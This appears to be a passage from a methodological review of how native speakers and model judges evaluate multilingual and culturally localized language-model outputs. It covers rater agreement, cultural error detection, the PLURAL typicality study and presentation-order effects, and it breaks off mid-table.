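The researchers recruited native speakers from the region where each variety is spoken. An outside company supplied three raters per language, and the researchers hired an additional expert for 43 of the languages. That comes to about 184 people, but the study's main table lists 1,934, perhaps because it counts some people several times.

Raters saw two answers to the same prompt in random order and graded each from 1 to 5. Equal grades counted as a tie. The answers came from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 with web search, and Llama 4 Maverick with and without web search. At least three people graded each pair.

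| Dimension | Pairs | Krippendorff's α | Ratings within one point of each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1,820 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Tone | 1,410 | 0.86 | 77% |
| Localized tone | 1,815 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Localized factuality | 1,378 | 0.84 | 78% |
| All | 6,423 | 0.84 | 80% |

These values of α are far above the 0.25 to 0.36 that Song and colleagues obtained from translators who could see both translations. Training probably explains part of the difference. Raters practised on English examples that the researchers had graded, and anyone who matched fewer than 80% of those grades had to retrain. In an early pilot, the researchers struggled to agree on localized tone in five languages they spoke. After they revised the prompts and guides, the share of ratings within one point rose from 75% to 84% in those languages, although it fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Such training helps raters apply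 one standard consistently, but it may also suppress real differences of opinion.

The last two columns are hard to reconcile. If a fifth of the pairs of ratings differ by two points or more, the average squared difference is at least 0.2 × 2² = 0.8. The published standard deviation is 1.20, so two ratings picked at random would have an average squared difference of about 2 × 1.20² = 2.88. The version of α based on squared differences could then be no higher than:

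1 − 0.8 / 2.88 ≈ 0.72

Other versions of α can be higher, but an α of 0.84 does not mean that raters usually gave the same grade. Qwen3-4B, a small model that graded the same answers, matched the human grade only 35% of the time and still reached an α of 0.81.

### Grading in pairs helped model judges

*MENLO* also reports that model judges grade answers much better in pairs than one at a time. The human raters always saw both answers, so the study did not test whether this holds for people.

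MENLO had eight models grade answers using the scoring guides, either one at a time or two together, and checked whether their grades implied the same winner, or the same tie, as the human grades. Seeing both answers raised agreement for every model, by between 10 and 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, went from 42% to 59%. Showing the models three graded examples instead barely helped them pick winners. The scoring guides mattered less when models could see both answers, perhaps because they could already compare one answer with the other.

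Model judges did worst on localized factuality. Even when grading responses in pairs, none matched the human outcome more than 43% of the time, compared with up to 70% for tone. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025 working without web search, and the researchers suggest search might help.

A later experiment in the same study compared people and model judges more directly. The researchers used one trained judge to improve Qwen3-4B's answers, then had a different trained judge and native speakers of ten languages compare the new answers with the old ones. The judge preferred the new answers in 70% of comparisons and the old ones in 10%, a preference margin of 0.38. The native speakers preferred the new answers 56% of the time and the old ones 35%, a margin of 0.11. The researchers suspect that model judges reward a "stylistic caricature" of native speech. The gap may also arise because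 both judges were trained on the same data, so answers tuned to score well with one would tend to score well with the other.

### What native speakers notice

*JuICE* (2026) tested whether model judges can find the cultural errors that native speakers recognize. The study recruited 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, each of whom had spent at least half their life in their country. Models wrote 1,050 responses, including stories and practical advice, in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers marked the passages that seemed wrong in each response and explained why. Two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Native speakers then reviewed the findings, and the dataset kept only the 7,470 errors that every reviewer accepted.

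The researchers call an error "thin" if it is on the surface or easy to verify, such as a misspelling or a wrong date. A "thick" error takes more interpretation. One story set in Indonesia got a connotation wrong when it described the scent of jasmine as "a harbinger of peace", because many Indonesian readers associate the scent with death and spirits. Another response listed only correct examples of Indonesia's minority religions, but it lacked context because it left out Catholicism and Confucianism, which the state recognizes.

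Looking up facts is a poor way to find such errors. One response described black garlic in chocolate truffles as a modern Korean dessert. The response passed a check against a documented norm, that Korean garlic bread is often sweet, but the Korean annotators found the combination unnatural.

The researchers scored each judge by comparing the passages it marked with those in the dataset. Two passages matched if the words they shared made up more than a fifth of all the words in either. The jasmine error, "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", is nine words long. A judge that marked "scent of jasmine" would get credit for sharing three of the nine words, but one that marked only "jasmine" would not, because it would share just one.

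Precision is the share of a judge's marked passages that match a real error, and recall is the share of real errors it finds. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a precision of 0.465 and a recall of 0.554:

F1 = 2 × 0.465 × 0.554 / (0.465 + 0.554) ≈ 0.51

Even without strict matching, when judges had only to decide whether a sentence contained an error, the best F1 was 0.57. Among the six best judges, recall ranged from 38% to 69% for factual inaccuracies, from 25% to 55% for connotation, and from 19% to 31% for missing context. No judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had originally marked. The models tested were current in May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

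But the native speakers missed many errors too. In the Bengali responses, they marked an average of 2.9 errors per response, while Gemini 3 Pro marked 9.5. Native reviewers accepted 91% of Gemini's findings and 87% of those by another native speaker. For the American responses, the figures were 84% and 64%. The models' explanations may have persuaded some reviewers, but many of the errors were probably real. Of the errors the native speakers found, 46.5% were thick, compared with 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found.

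The case for using native speakers rather than model judges is therefore strongest for connotation and missing context. For grammar and checkable facts, a model can usefully suggest errors for a native speaker to confirm. Neither study compared native speakers with fluent non-native speakers, so the evidence does not show that only a native speaker could have noticed the jasmine.

### Scoring idioms, puns and holidays separately

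In *Be My Cheese?*, Van Doren, Ford and colleagues (2026) had raters score both the whole text and selected phrases, because a rater who gives only one grade to a text may overlook a failed joke in it. Seven models translated five English marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language graded the translations. The title comes from a Valentine's Day pun, "Will you brie mine?", which models often translated as "be my cheese".

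Raters gave each full translation a score from 0 to 3 for content, style, suitability for the audience and overall quality. They then used the same scale for 25 phrases, with an extra option for phrases left in English. Each rater scored the same phrases from all seven models, which made 25 × 7 × 5 × 15 = 13,125 ratings.

| Type of phrase | Number | Average score | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holidays (e.g. "Labor Day") | 4 | 2.20 | 0.38 |
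| Cultural concepts (e.g. "cheesemongers") | 13 | 2.19 | 0.44 |
| Idioms (e.g. "icing on the cake") | 4 | 1.65 | 0.40 |
| Puns (e.g. "Feline Good") | 4 | 1.45 | 0.31 |

Overall quality averaged 1.68 for the full texts, but there was a gap between holidays and puns. Models left idioms in English more often than any other type of phrase. There were only four puns and four idioms, so the averages depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose. In their statistical analysis, scores varied more between phrases than between strict and lenient raters.

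The same method could work for rationales. In the invented trial with the Japanese proverb, raters could have graded the suggestion about thanking one's boss separately from the explanation as a whole.

### Can one rater speak for a culture?

According to *JuICE*, the Indonesian readers' objection to jasmine is strongest among the Javanese. A native speaker from another Indonesian island might find nothing sinister in the scent. Age and education also matter. The study's annotators came largely from universities, and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men.

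Native speakers can give the same response opposite grades. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers graded the cultural appropriateness of chatbot responses from 1 to 5, and each of the 50 most disputed responses received both a 1 and a 5. One prompt asked for a Facebook post about the supposed harms of the hijab, and the response got two 5s and a 1, partly because raters disagreed about how to grade a refusal. Because the researchers picked these 50 cases for their disagreement, the sample doesn't show how common such disagreement is. By contrast, *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) reports high agreement (α above 0.91) in Bangladesh and Singapore, where three annotators per response judged whether it was acceptable in the local context. They chose between "appropriate", "inappropriate" and "unsure", which leaves less room to differ than a five-point scale.

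A low α does not always mean that a community is divided, because α can be low when most items receive similar scores, even if raters rarely differ by much. Van Doren and colleagues found the lowest α for Hindi and Mandarin, about 0.27, and the highest for Dutch, 0.57. They suggest that differences in cultural interpretation contributed to the low values. But on their other measure, Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance differently, Hindi had the highest agreement of all 15 languages, 0.64 compared with 0.56 for Dutch. With five raters per language, both rankings are uncertain.

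Researchers also decide how much disagreement remains in their results. *JuICE* requires every reviewer to accept an error, which removes the contested ones. *MENLO* settled grades by majority vote, but when testing model judges, it used the expert's grades wherever these existed, so in those cases one person's judgment represented the whole language.

A majority vote includes more people's judgments but still hides the minority opinion. Suppose 60% of a community would find a phrase rude. A randomly chosen rater would call it rude with probability 0.60, and a majority of five such raters would do so with probability 0.68. Either way, the recorded result is only "rude" or "not rude". Publishing the split, such as three to two, shows that opinions differ, though five people are too few to estimate the 60% precisely.

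Disagreement among native speakers also affects how to judge a model's mistakes. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI system in a short scenario had shown a given behaviour, such as stereotyping. The scenarios were in English, and the question was not about language. Four model judges agreed most with the majority in the countries where people agreed most with one another. A judge that often disagrees with the majority may misunderstand the culture, or people in that culture may be divided on the questions. Comparing how often the judge and another native speaker agree with the majority would help to distinguish these explanations.

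## Asking which answer is typical of a country: the PLURAL study

When people from one country disagree about an answer, a researcher can ask them to set their own opinions aside and judge what is typical of their country. PLURAL, a dataset from July 2026, took this approach and asked 176 people from India, Brazil and Japan to compare language models' responses and say which was more typical of their country's values.

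PLURAL contains about 500,000 examples meant to teach models the values of 20 countries. It draws on the Integrated Values Survey, which covers representative samples from 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 respondents per country and had language models turn each person's survey answers into requests for advice. Each request came with one response the person would probably like and one they would probably dislike. For example, a Zimbabwean's view on putting country before family became a farmer's question about leaving elderly parents to fight in a war. The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, for each of five countries.

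### What the evaluators saw

The test prompts came from the benchmark in *LLM-GLOBE* (Karinshak, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which is built around nine dimensions of culture, such as assertiveness and acceptance of hierarchy. People wrote 90 of its 900 dilemmas, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each asks for a decision and a short explanation. The PLURAL researchers picked 36 of the dilemmas for human evaluation.

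In one published example, a senior job opens up at the reader's company, but applying would mean competing with several coworkers. Response A applies, citing self-worth and growth. Response B declines, to protect relationships with colleagues. A Japanese evaluator then had to answer this question:

"Which response is more typical of values commonly held in Japan?"

A note reminded evaluators that they should think about Japan overall and that its values might not match their own. In a separate question, they chose which response better matched their own values, and they could also leave comments.

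Each evaluator judged responses to 10 prompts. The responses appeared in random order, and evaluators could not call a tie. In one comparison, 104 evaluators chose between the PLURAL-trained model and the original Llama. In the other, 72 evaluators from India and Brazil chose between the PLURAL-trained model and a Llama trained on Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences among responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced that dataset, also surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 models.

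In *SpeechCritic*, both rationales in a pair had to name the same winner. In *PLURAL*, the two responses could give opposite decisions, so an evaluator could choose between them after reading only "I would not apply for the job". The results therefore probably reflect which decisions seemed typical more than how well either model explained them.

### Typical of the country, or right for me?

The researchers asked which answer was typical of a country for two reasons. First, asking people separately about their country and themselves helps them keep the two apart. Second, the panel was too small and unrepresentative for its members' own values to stand for a nation's. About three quarters of the evaluators were men, and most of the Indians and Brazilians were under 30. Evaluators may still know the values of people unlike themselves, as a 25-year-old man in Delhi may know his grandmother's.

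The two questions measure different things. Suppose 60% of a country's adults would turn down the promotion, and everyone knows this is the majority view. A representative panel would choose Response B 60% of the time when asked about its own values, but every time when asked what is typical. Now suppose only 40% would turn the job down, but everyone believes most people would. The panel would choose B 40% of the time when asked about its own values, and still every time when asked what is typical.

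A stereotyped answer can win because the typicality question measures what people believe about their country, and those beliefs may be outdated or may never have been true. One Japanese evaluator wrote that society as a whole emphasises harmony, but that "I personally place more importance on individual expression". If most Japanese people felt the same way, the question would record a preference for harmony that few of them held.

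The researchers support their choice by citing *On “Nationology”* (Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues, 2021), which argues that culture is by definition collective and that averaging over many individuals removes random variation. That is a good argument for averaging people's own values, as the Integrated Values Survey does. It is weaker when each person is guessing the average, because averaging only cancels errors in different directions. If everyone holds the same stereotype, a larger panel will measure that stereotype more precisely but won't correct it.

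The evaluators' answers about their own values could help here, because it would be a warning sign if people often called one response typical but personally preferred the other. However, the researchers analysed only the typicality answers.

Neither question measures what people want from an AI system. *ValueCompass* (2024) asked people in seven countries whether AI should uphold particular values when helping someone in a given situation. Their answers could well differ from their answers to the other two questions. A person might agree that favouring men for jobs is typical of their country and still not want a chatbot to recommend it. The PLURAL researchers also raise this problem, and leave open whether a model that endorsed such a view would be representing a culture faithfully or reproducing a harmful bias.

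### Results by country

The last two columns give the estimated probability that an evaluator called the PLURAL-trained model's response more typical.

| Country | Evaluators | Men | Under 30 | Against original Llama | Against Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68 | 53 | 52 | 72% | 62% |
| Brazil | 75 | 57 | 41 | 58% | 52% |
| Japan | 33 | 20 | 3 | 71% | not tested |
| All | 176 | 130 | 96 | 66% | 57% |

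The Indian results, the Japanese result, and the overall result against the original Llama differ significantly from 50%. The two Brazilian results and the overall result against Community Alignment do not. The overall preference margin δ is 0.16 against the original Llama and 0.07 against Community Alignment.

These estimates come from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which allows for some evaluators and some prompts favouring one model more than others do. In the overall analysis, the probability p that an evaluator picks the PLURAL-trained model is given by:

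log(p / (1 − p)) = β + evaluator effect + prompt effect + country effect

The analysis treats evaluators and prompts as separate random samples, and judgements as independent only after accounting for the evaluator and the prompt. The null hypothesis is that β is zero, which would mean an even split for a typical evaluator and prompt.

The researchers report z = 4.26 for the overall comparison with the original Llama, where z is β divided by its standard error. A probability of 66% corresponds to β ≈ 0.66, so the standard error is about 0.66 / 4.26 ≈ 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 0.36 to 0.97, or from 59% to 72% as a probability. Treating all 1,040 judgements as independent would have given a much narrower interval, from 63% to 69%.

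The results don't establish that the training worked better in India than in Brazil. One estimate can be significant while another isn't, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't report a test of that difference.

The evaluators' preferences by country also don't match the automated results. GPT-5 Mini, a model judge, scored each response from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension, and the researchers compared the average scores with those from an international survey of middle managers. Training reduced the error relative to the survey in all five countries, with the smallest reduction in Japan (15.7%). The error fell by 27.7% in India, yet Indian and Japanese evaluators preferred the trained model about equally often.

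A win over the original Llama also does not show that a response was specifically Japanese or Indian. On the nine dimensions, the average distance between the five trained models was only 18% of the distance between the countries. Perhaps evaluators in all three countries liked a change the models shared. Showing Japanese evaluators the Indian model's responses alongside the Japanese model's would have tested this.

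### Choosing the prompts where the models differ most

The 36 prompts were those with the largest gaps between GPT-5 Mini's scores for the two models' responses. If both models advise a manager to base bonuses on merit, an evaluator's choice between the responses is weak evidence about values. Choosing prompts with large gaps avoids asking people to judge such pairs.

Researchers had used similar methods before. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranks prompts automatically so that each human comparison is more informative. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition*, chose prompts for which two models' responses were least similar in meaning. They penalized prompts that resembled those already chosen, to keep the selection from filling up with examples of a single weakness. *Evaluating Reward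 Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) applies the idea to reward models, which score responses.

The rule itself favours neither model, because the size of a gap does not depend on which model did better. It may still have helped the PLURAL-trained model a little. Training had moved that model towards each country's survey scores on average, so the largest gaps may mostly be cases where it had moved a long way towards them.

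The selection also limits what the win rate describes. The 36 prompts are 4% of the benchmark. Suppose the trained model wins 66% of the time on those and evaluators split evenly on the other 96%. Its win rate across the whole benchmark would be:

0.04 × 0.66 + 0.96 × 0.50 ≈ 0.506

The true figure is probably higher, since the models must differ on other prompts too, but the study gives no way to estimate it. Even the full benchmark consists of dilemmas written to bring out values, but many everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, hardly involve values.

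Large gaps may also make it easier for a caricature to win. If a country scores 5 out of 7 on assertiveness and the two responses score 1 and 7, most evaluators would presumably choose the 7 because it is closer, even though it is far more assertive than the country. A forced choice between two extremes shows which direction people think is typical, but not how far a response should go. PLURAL's training examples might encourage such extremes, because the model that wrote them had instructions to "take sides" and avoid sounding neutral.

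### Limiting length

The researchers asked both models to keep their responses under 100 words. Such a limit makes length less likely to reveal which model wrote a response or to sway evaluators.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much length can matter to experts. Lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at different levels of quality, and the better documents were almost always longer. The researchers then generated versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones. When 12 of the lawyers repeated 300 comparisons with these versions, they chose the better document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

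Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part that comes from length, L, and a remainder, Q. If lengthening the weaker document only reverses the effect of length, then:

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L ≈ 0.133 and Q ≈ 0.070, so length would account for about two thirds of the original advantage. The researchers caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of L reflects quality.

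In the original comparisons, a larger difference in word count did not make lawyers significantly more likely to choose the better document. They may have responded mainly to which document was longer, and a shared limit does not remove that cue. In the promotion example, Response A has 93 words and Response B has 82. But a difference that small is hard to notice, and the limit rules out gaps of several hundred words like those in the legal documents.

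### English responses and the nationality criterion

The models that generated PLURAL's training data were told to write in English. The responses in the human evaluation seem to have been in English too. The published example for a Japanese evaluator is in English, and Karinshak and colleagues provide their prompts only in English and Chinese.

The study recruited evaluators by nationality through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. People of a given nationality probably know their country's values, but they may not still live there, speak English well or share a native language. The Indian evaluators listed 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Kashmiri, and the Brazilians listed Korean and Italian as well as Portuguese.

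Using English also narrows the panel. A Japanese person who takes surveys in English may have unusual views on how Japanese people behave at work, or at least more experience of foreign workplaces than most. Because the responses were in English, evaluators could judge the values in them but not cultural nuances of language, such as whether a Japanese sentence is polite enough for a boss.

### An earlier comparison: CultureBank

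In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a much smaller evaluation with a broader question. They collected descriptions of cultural customs from TikTok and Reddit, trained models on the TikTok descriptions, and tested the models on requests for advice, such as how to thank waiters in Japan without causing offence.

Two annotators compared 200 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, they made one overall choice based on cultural awareness, readability and relevance to the question, with ties allowed. They preferred one of the trained models to GPT-4 in 46% of comparisons, called a tie in 38%, and preferred GPT-4 in the remaining 16%.

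Because annotators made one choice covering three qualities, these figures don't show whether the trained model won on cultural awareness. Shi and colleagues observed that their models gave shorter and more direct answers, while GPT-4 often wrote long lists of generic advice. An annotator could have preferred the shorter answer because it was easier to read. GPT-4's lists may also have weakened the blinding by making its answers recognizable.

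Both annotators judged the first 50 pairs and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87 (like α, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement). They then divided the other 150 pairs between them, so only one person judged each.

High agreement does not show that the annotators are experts on the cultures they judge. Two outsiders can agree closely if both rely on an obvious cue, such as whether an answer names a local cheese. Shi and colleagues report that people found it hard to decide which answer was more culturally aware, partly because they did not belong to the cultural group. Shi's team recommended involving annotators from around the world, which the PLURAL researchers did two years later.

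## Effects of presentation order: PARIKSHA and HelpSteer2

An order effect can make two equally good models look different if one of them appears first more often. Suppose raters pick the first output 60% of the time whatever it contains, and model B appears first in 70% of trials. B then wins 60% of those trials and 40% of the others:

0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.54

If each model appeared first equally often, B would win 50% of trials. In general, if appearing first adds b to an output's chance of winning, a model that appears first in a share q of trials gains a preference margin of b(2q − 1) from order alone. Here b is 0.10 and q is 0.70, so the false margin is 0.04. Adding more raters would only make this margin look more certain.

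### PARIKSHA: native speakers of ten Indian languages

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Odia. The models are now out of date, but few studies have collected so many judgements from native speakers. The raters worked for Karya, an Indian data company that recruits in rural and marginalized communities, and most had never worked with a language model's responses. They did the tasks on smartphones and recorded a spoken reason for each pairwise choice.

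Native speakers wrote 20 prompts per language: five on health, five on finance and ten on local culture. One Kannada prompt was about why film actors rise in politics in neighbouring states but not in Karnataka.

In the pairwise task, raters saw two responses without the models' names and chose one or called a tie. In the single-output task, they scored one response for language, for how well it did the task, and for whether it contained made-up claims. Three people judged every item, for a total of about 91,000 judgements across the two tasks. Most raters found the pairwise task easier, partly because the single-output task required online searches to check claims. Agreement (Fleiss' κ) was 0.54 for pairs and 0.49 for single outputs. Pairwise agreement was lower on cultural prompts (0.50) than on the rest (0.57).

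Each model appeared first and second equally often. Watts and colleagues also repeated 10% of the comparisons, about 1,970, with the two responses swapped. The human verdict stayed the same in over 90% of these on average, whereas overall judgements in *SpeechCritic* matched in only 27% of repeats. Different raters agreed only moderately, so the 90% consistency suggests that the same people judged both versions, and some may have remembered their first answer.

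### What a swapped repeat can show

A rater who changes an answer when the responses are swapped may be influenced by position or may just be inconsistent. In *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), judges ranked four responses twice, in opposite orders. The paper acknowledges that order effects can't be separated from ordinary variation without repeats in the same order.

Suppose a rater chooses A with probability 0.60 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. If the judgements are independent, two made in the same order agree 0.60² + 0.40² = 52% of the time, and two made in opposite orders agree 2 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of the time. The gap equals 4b², where b is the shift from 0.50 due to order, here 0.10. An order effect that turns an even split into 60–40 therefore reduces consistency by only four percentage points, which a small panel would probably miss.

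The direction of the changes is more informative. In swapped repeats, this rater picks the output shown first both times in 36% of cases (0.60²) and the output shown second both times in 16% (0.40²). The difference of 20 points equals 2b. Ordinary inconsistency adds equally to both counts, so it cancels out when they are subtracted.

By the same reasoning, a change rate below 10% in *PARIKSHA* means that b was below 0.05 in the repeated comparisons, even if every changed verdict favoured the first response both times. Watts and colleagues also found no particular lean towards either position across all the comparisons, which is more direct evidence because each model appeared equally often in both positions.

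### Do people favour the first output or the second?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five annotators per task to say which of two responses was better and by how much, without a tie option. The combined judgement favoured the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. In the remaining tasks, the annotators' scores averaged roughly zero. Excluding those, the second response won 53% of about 7,100 tasks, too large a lead to be due to chance.

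The preference for the second response may not be an order effect. The researchers suggest that annotators may have remembered the later response better, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Annotators also scored each response for helpfulness, and the second scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This gap, similar to the one in preferences, would point to stronger models if annotators had seen the responses separately. But they saw both together, so order could have influenced the scores too.

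In an earlier test that changed only the order of the texts, *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 75 people judged 750 pairs, and the researchers counted how often they chose the same position in both orders. Random choices would favour the first position both times in about 25% of cases, and the second both times in another 25%. For people, the higher of these two rates was 20%, and the researchers concluded that people were less biased than most models.

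A figure below 25% is still compatible with an order effect. Koo and colleagues published only the larger human figure, 20%, so b could be anywhere from zero, if people chose the other position both times equally often, to 0.10, if they never did. They published both figures for GPT-4, which chose the first response both times in 17% of cases and the second both times in 6%. Both are below 25%, yet GPT-4 clearly leaned towards the first response.

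More recent human results range from almost no order effect to a very large one. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons on a scale from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). The overall average was −0.003, but two groups of raters leaned in opposite directions. Programmers judging code favored the first response, averaging −0.128, more than six standard errors from zero. Fluent speakers judging responses in 13 languages favored the second, averaging 0.042. Both averages are small relative to the spread of scores, and the researchers again warn that the models may not have been evenly split between first and second position.

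Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, found a far larger effect among programmers who used their tool for everyday work. The tool showed two code suggestions, one above the other. Users accepted the first with Tab and the second with Shift+Tab. They chose the first in 86% of votes, which makes b about 0.36. The median time to accept the first was six seconds, so the researchers doubt that users pressed Tab automatically. But the first suggestion was easier to accept, so the study can't separate the effect of convenience from that of order. In a comparison of rationales, both choices should take the same effort.

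A later study of code judges, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026), kept only the Copilot Arena votes for the second suggestion, because users who accepted the first might not have read the second. This discards most of the votes, and a judge that always chose the second suggestion would score perfectly unless the researchers shuffled the order again.

Replacing people with models does not solve the problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that eight model judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average when the presentation order was swapped, and the best judge did so 24% of the time. These figures also include inconsistency that has nothing to do with order.

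### Three ways to balance the order

The simplest method is to toss a coin for every trial. *DARC* (2026) describes doing this separately for each annotator and each comparison, and *WorldJen* (2026), in which seven people compared videos, randomised the sides for each pair. The table compares coin-tossing with two alternatives for a rater who has time for 40 judgements.

| Method | Different pairs judged | How often each model comes first | Main cost |
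|---|---|---|---|
| Independent randomisation: toss a coin for each trial | 40 | 26 to 14 or more uneven about 8% of the time | Imbalance by chance |
| Blocked randomisation: in every four trials, shuffle two with A first and two with B first | 40 | 20 to 20 | The last trial in a block is predictable |
| Both orders: show every pair twice, swapped | 20 | 20 to 20, and equal within each pair | Half as many pairs; raters may remember |

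The benefit of blocking depends on b. If two models are equally good, the variance per judgement is 0.25 with independent randomisation and 0.25 − b² with blocking. When b is 0.10, blocking improves precision about as much as collecting 4% more judgements. When b is 0.36, as in *Copilot Arena*, blocking improves precision about as much as doubling the number of judgements.

Blocking takes no extra rating time, so it is worth doing even for a small gain. The researcher should block separately for each rater, so that no rater sees one model first much more often than the other. With four raters, two can see A first on a given item while the other two see B first. A rater who recognises A's style might work out which model comes next, but varying the block size makes that harder.

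Showing every pair in both orders cancels the order effect within each pair, but it doubles the work for a small panel, and a consistent rater's second answer adds little new information about the models. A long delay between the two showings helps, but requires raters to return. Repeating only 10% of the pairs, as Watts and colleagues did, takes less work, but gives only four repeats in a set of 40 pairs.

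*PriorProof* (2026) describes a more intensive check, in which four raters each saw 12 pairs of mathematical proofs three times. At least two of the three showings must have the same order, so if the third is swapped, the researcher can compare ordinary inconsistency with the effect of the swap. Three of the raters chose the same proof every time for 11, 11 and 9 of the pairs, compared with 3 expected from random choices.

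The fourth rater was consistent on only four pairs and spent a median of about seven seconds on material meant to take 90 to 120. The researchers excluded this person using a rule they devised after seeing the results. They note that their consistency score can't distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who always chooses the same position. Counting how often the rater chose each position would help distinguish these two cases.

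### Estimating the order effect

A logistic model can estimate the difference between two systems and the order effect together. Let p be the probability that A wins, and let x be 1 when A appears first and −1 when it appears second. Then:

log(p / (1 − p)) = s + f·x

The system term s is positive if A is better and zero if the systems are equal. The order term f is positive if raters favour the first output and negative if they favour the second. The probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−s) when f is zero, and the probability that a rater prefers the first output is 1 / (1 + e^−f) when s is zero.

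Suppose A wins 15 of 20 trials when it appears first and 11 of 20 when it appears second. The log-odds are log(15/5) ≈ 1.10 and log(11/9) ≈ 0.20. Half their sum is s ≈ 0.65, and half their difference is f ≈ 0.45. A would win about 66% of the time without an order effect, and the first of two equal outputs would win about 61% of the time.

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.34, even if all 40 judgements are independent. The 95% interval for f runs from −0.22 to 1.12, so the first of two equal outputs might win from 44% to 75% of the time. Forty judgements are too few to show whether these raters have an order effect, so a non-significant f does not rule one out.

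The order term matters even when each output appears first equally often, because a strong order effect still pulls win rates towards 50%. Many raters choose the first output even when the second is better. Chi and colleagues randomised the order but fitted their ranking without an order term. On their estimates, the best model would beat the worst about 55% of the time. If the logistic model above holds and the first suggestion wins 86% of the time, the best model would win about 61% of the time without an order effect.

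With more than two systems, each gets its own score, and the difference between two scores replaces s. The order effect can also vary between raters or items. If half the panel favours the first output and half the second, a single f may be close to zero even though every rater has an order effect. A separate term for each rater would show this, but a small panel makes too few judgements to estimate these terms precisely.

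A single order term may still be enough to rank systems if the design is balanced. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) used a model as the judge and found that order effects differed significantly between the features being compared. But giving each feature its own order term moved the typical score by only 1% of the spread between scores. *DIAL* (2026), another method for model judges, estimates the order effect separately from how well the judges match human preferences.

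### VOX-DUB's fixed positions

No model can separate s from f if A always appears first. This makes Toloka's *VOX-DUB*, a 2025 comparison of AI dubbing systems, difficult to reuse.

Native speakers of English and Spanish with experience judging synthetic speech compared four commercial systems without knowing their names. They heard the original clip and two dubbed versions, then chose the better version or "same" on five aspects, such as pronunciation and emotion. The study used 168 clips, six pairs of systems and three listeners per comparison, producing 30,240 judgements across the two languages.

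Huo and colleagues found that each system had a fixed position in the released data. Since all four systems were compared with one another, this presumably means the order was fixed for each pair. Toloka does not say how it ordered the recordings for listeners, who may have heard them in a different order from the one in the data.

If listeners did hear them in a fixed order, the order effect alone could produce a complete ranking. Suppose the four systems are equally good, b is 0.10, and listeners always hear each system before those listed below it. The first system would win 60% of its comparisons, the second 53%, the third 47% and the fourth 40%.

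A fixed order also makes the data less reliable for testing a model judge. If the better system usually comes first, a judge that favours the first recording will score well even if it can't tell the recordings apart. Huo and colleagues therefore ran their judges on 126 English-to-Spanish comparisons in both orders and pooled the 252 predictions. This stops a judge from raising its score by favouring one position, but it can't correct any human judgements that order had already influenced.

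## Reasoning traces judged without a preference question

An order effect can decide the winner only when raters have to pick one. Researchers can instead ask people to score each reasoning trace, say whether two traces use the same reasoning, or work out which verdict a rationale supports. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 gave these tasks to speakers of the languages concerned.

### Scoring traces from 1 to 3

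In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) built a family of judge models that grade responses in many languages. Each model writes a reasoning trace, a short explanation and a score. The researchers trained the models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, partly to improve traces written in the user's language instead of English.

To check the traces, they recruited 20 native speakers of 12 languages. Each rater received 15 questions, with traces from a version of mR3 and from Qwen3-14B, the model it started from. Some of the models' answers were wrong. Raters scored two qualities:

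| Score | Factual correctness | Logical coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every statement is accurate and supported | Every step follows, with no gaps or contradictions |
| 2 | Minor errors or unverifiable claims, which leave the conclusion intact | Mostly logical, with small gaps or weak justifications |
| 1 | Clear errors or inventions that undermine the trace | Disjointed or contradictory |

The factual scale comes closer to measuring factual grounding than the MENLO guide does, because an unverifiable claim lowers the score by a point. Raters judged logic separately from truth, so a careful argument from a false premise could score 1 for facts and 3 for logic.

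In the raters' own languages, mR3's traces averaged 2.78 ± 0.30 for factual correctness and 2.67 ± 0.45 for logical coherence. Qwen3's averaged 2.06 ± 0.69 and 2.05 ± 0.71. The figures after ± are standard deviations, so they show the spread of the scores, not the precision of the averages. Each cell in the table below gives the factual score, then the logical one.

| Language | Raters | Qwen3, own language | mR3, own language | mR3, English |
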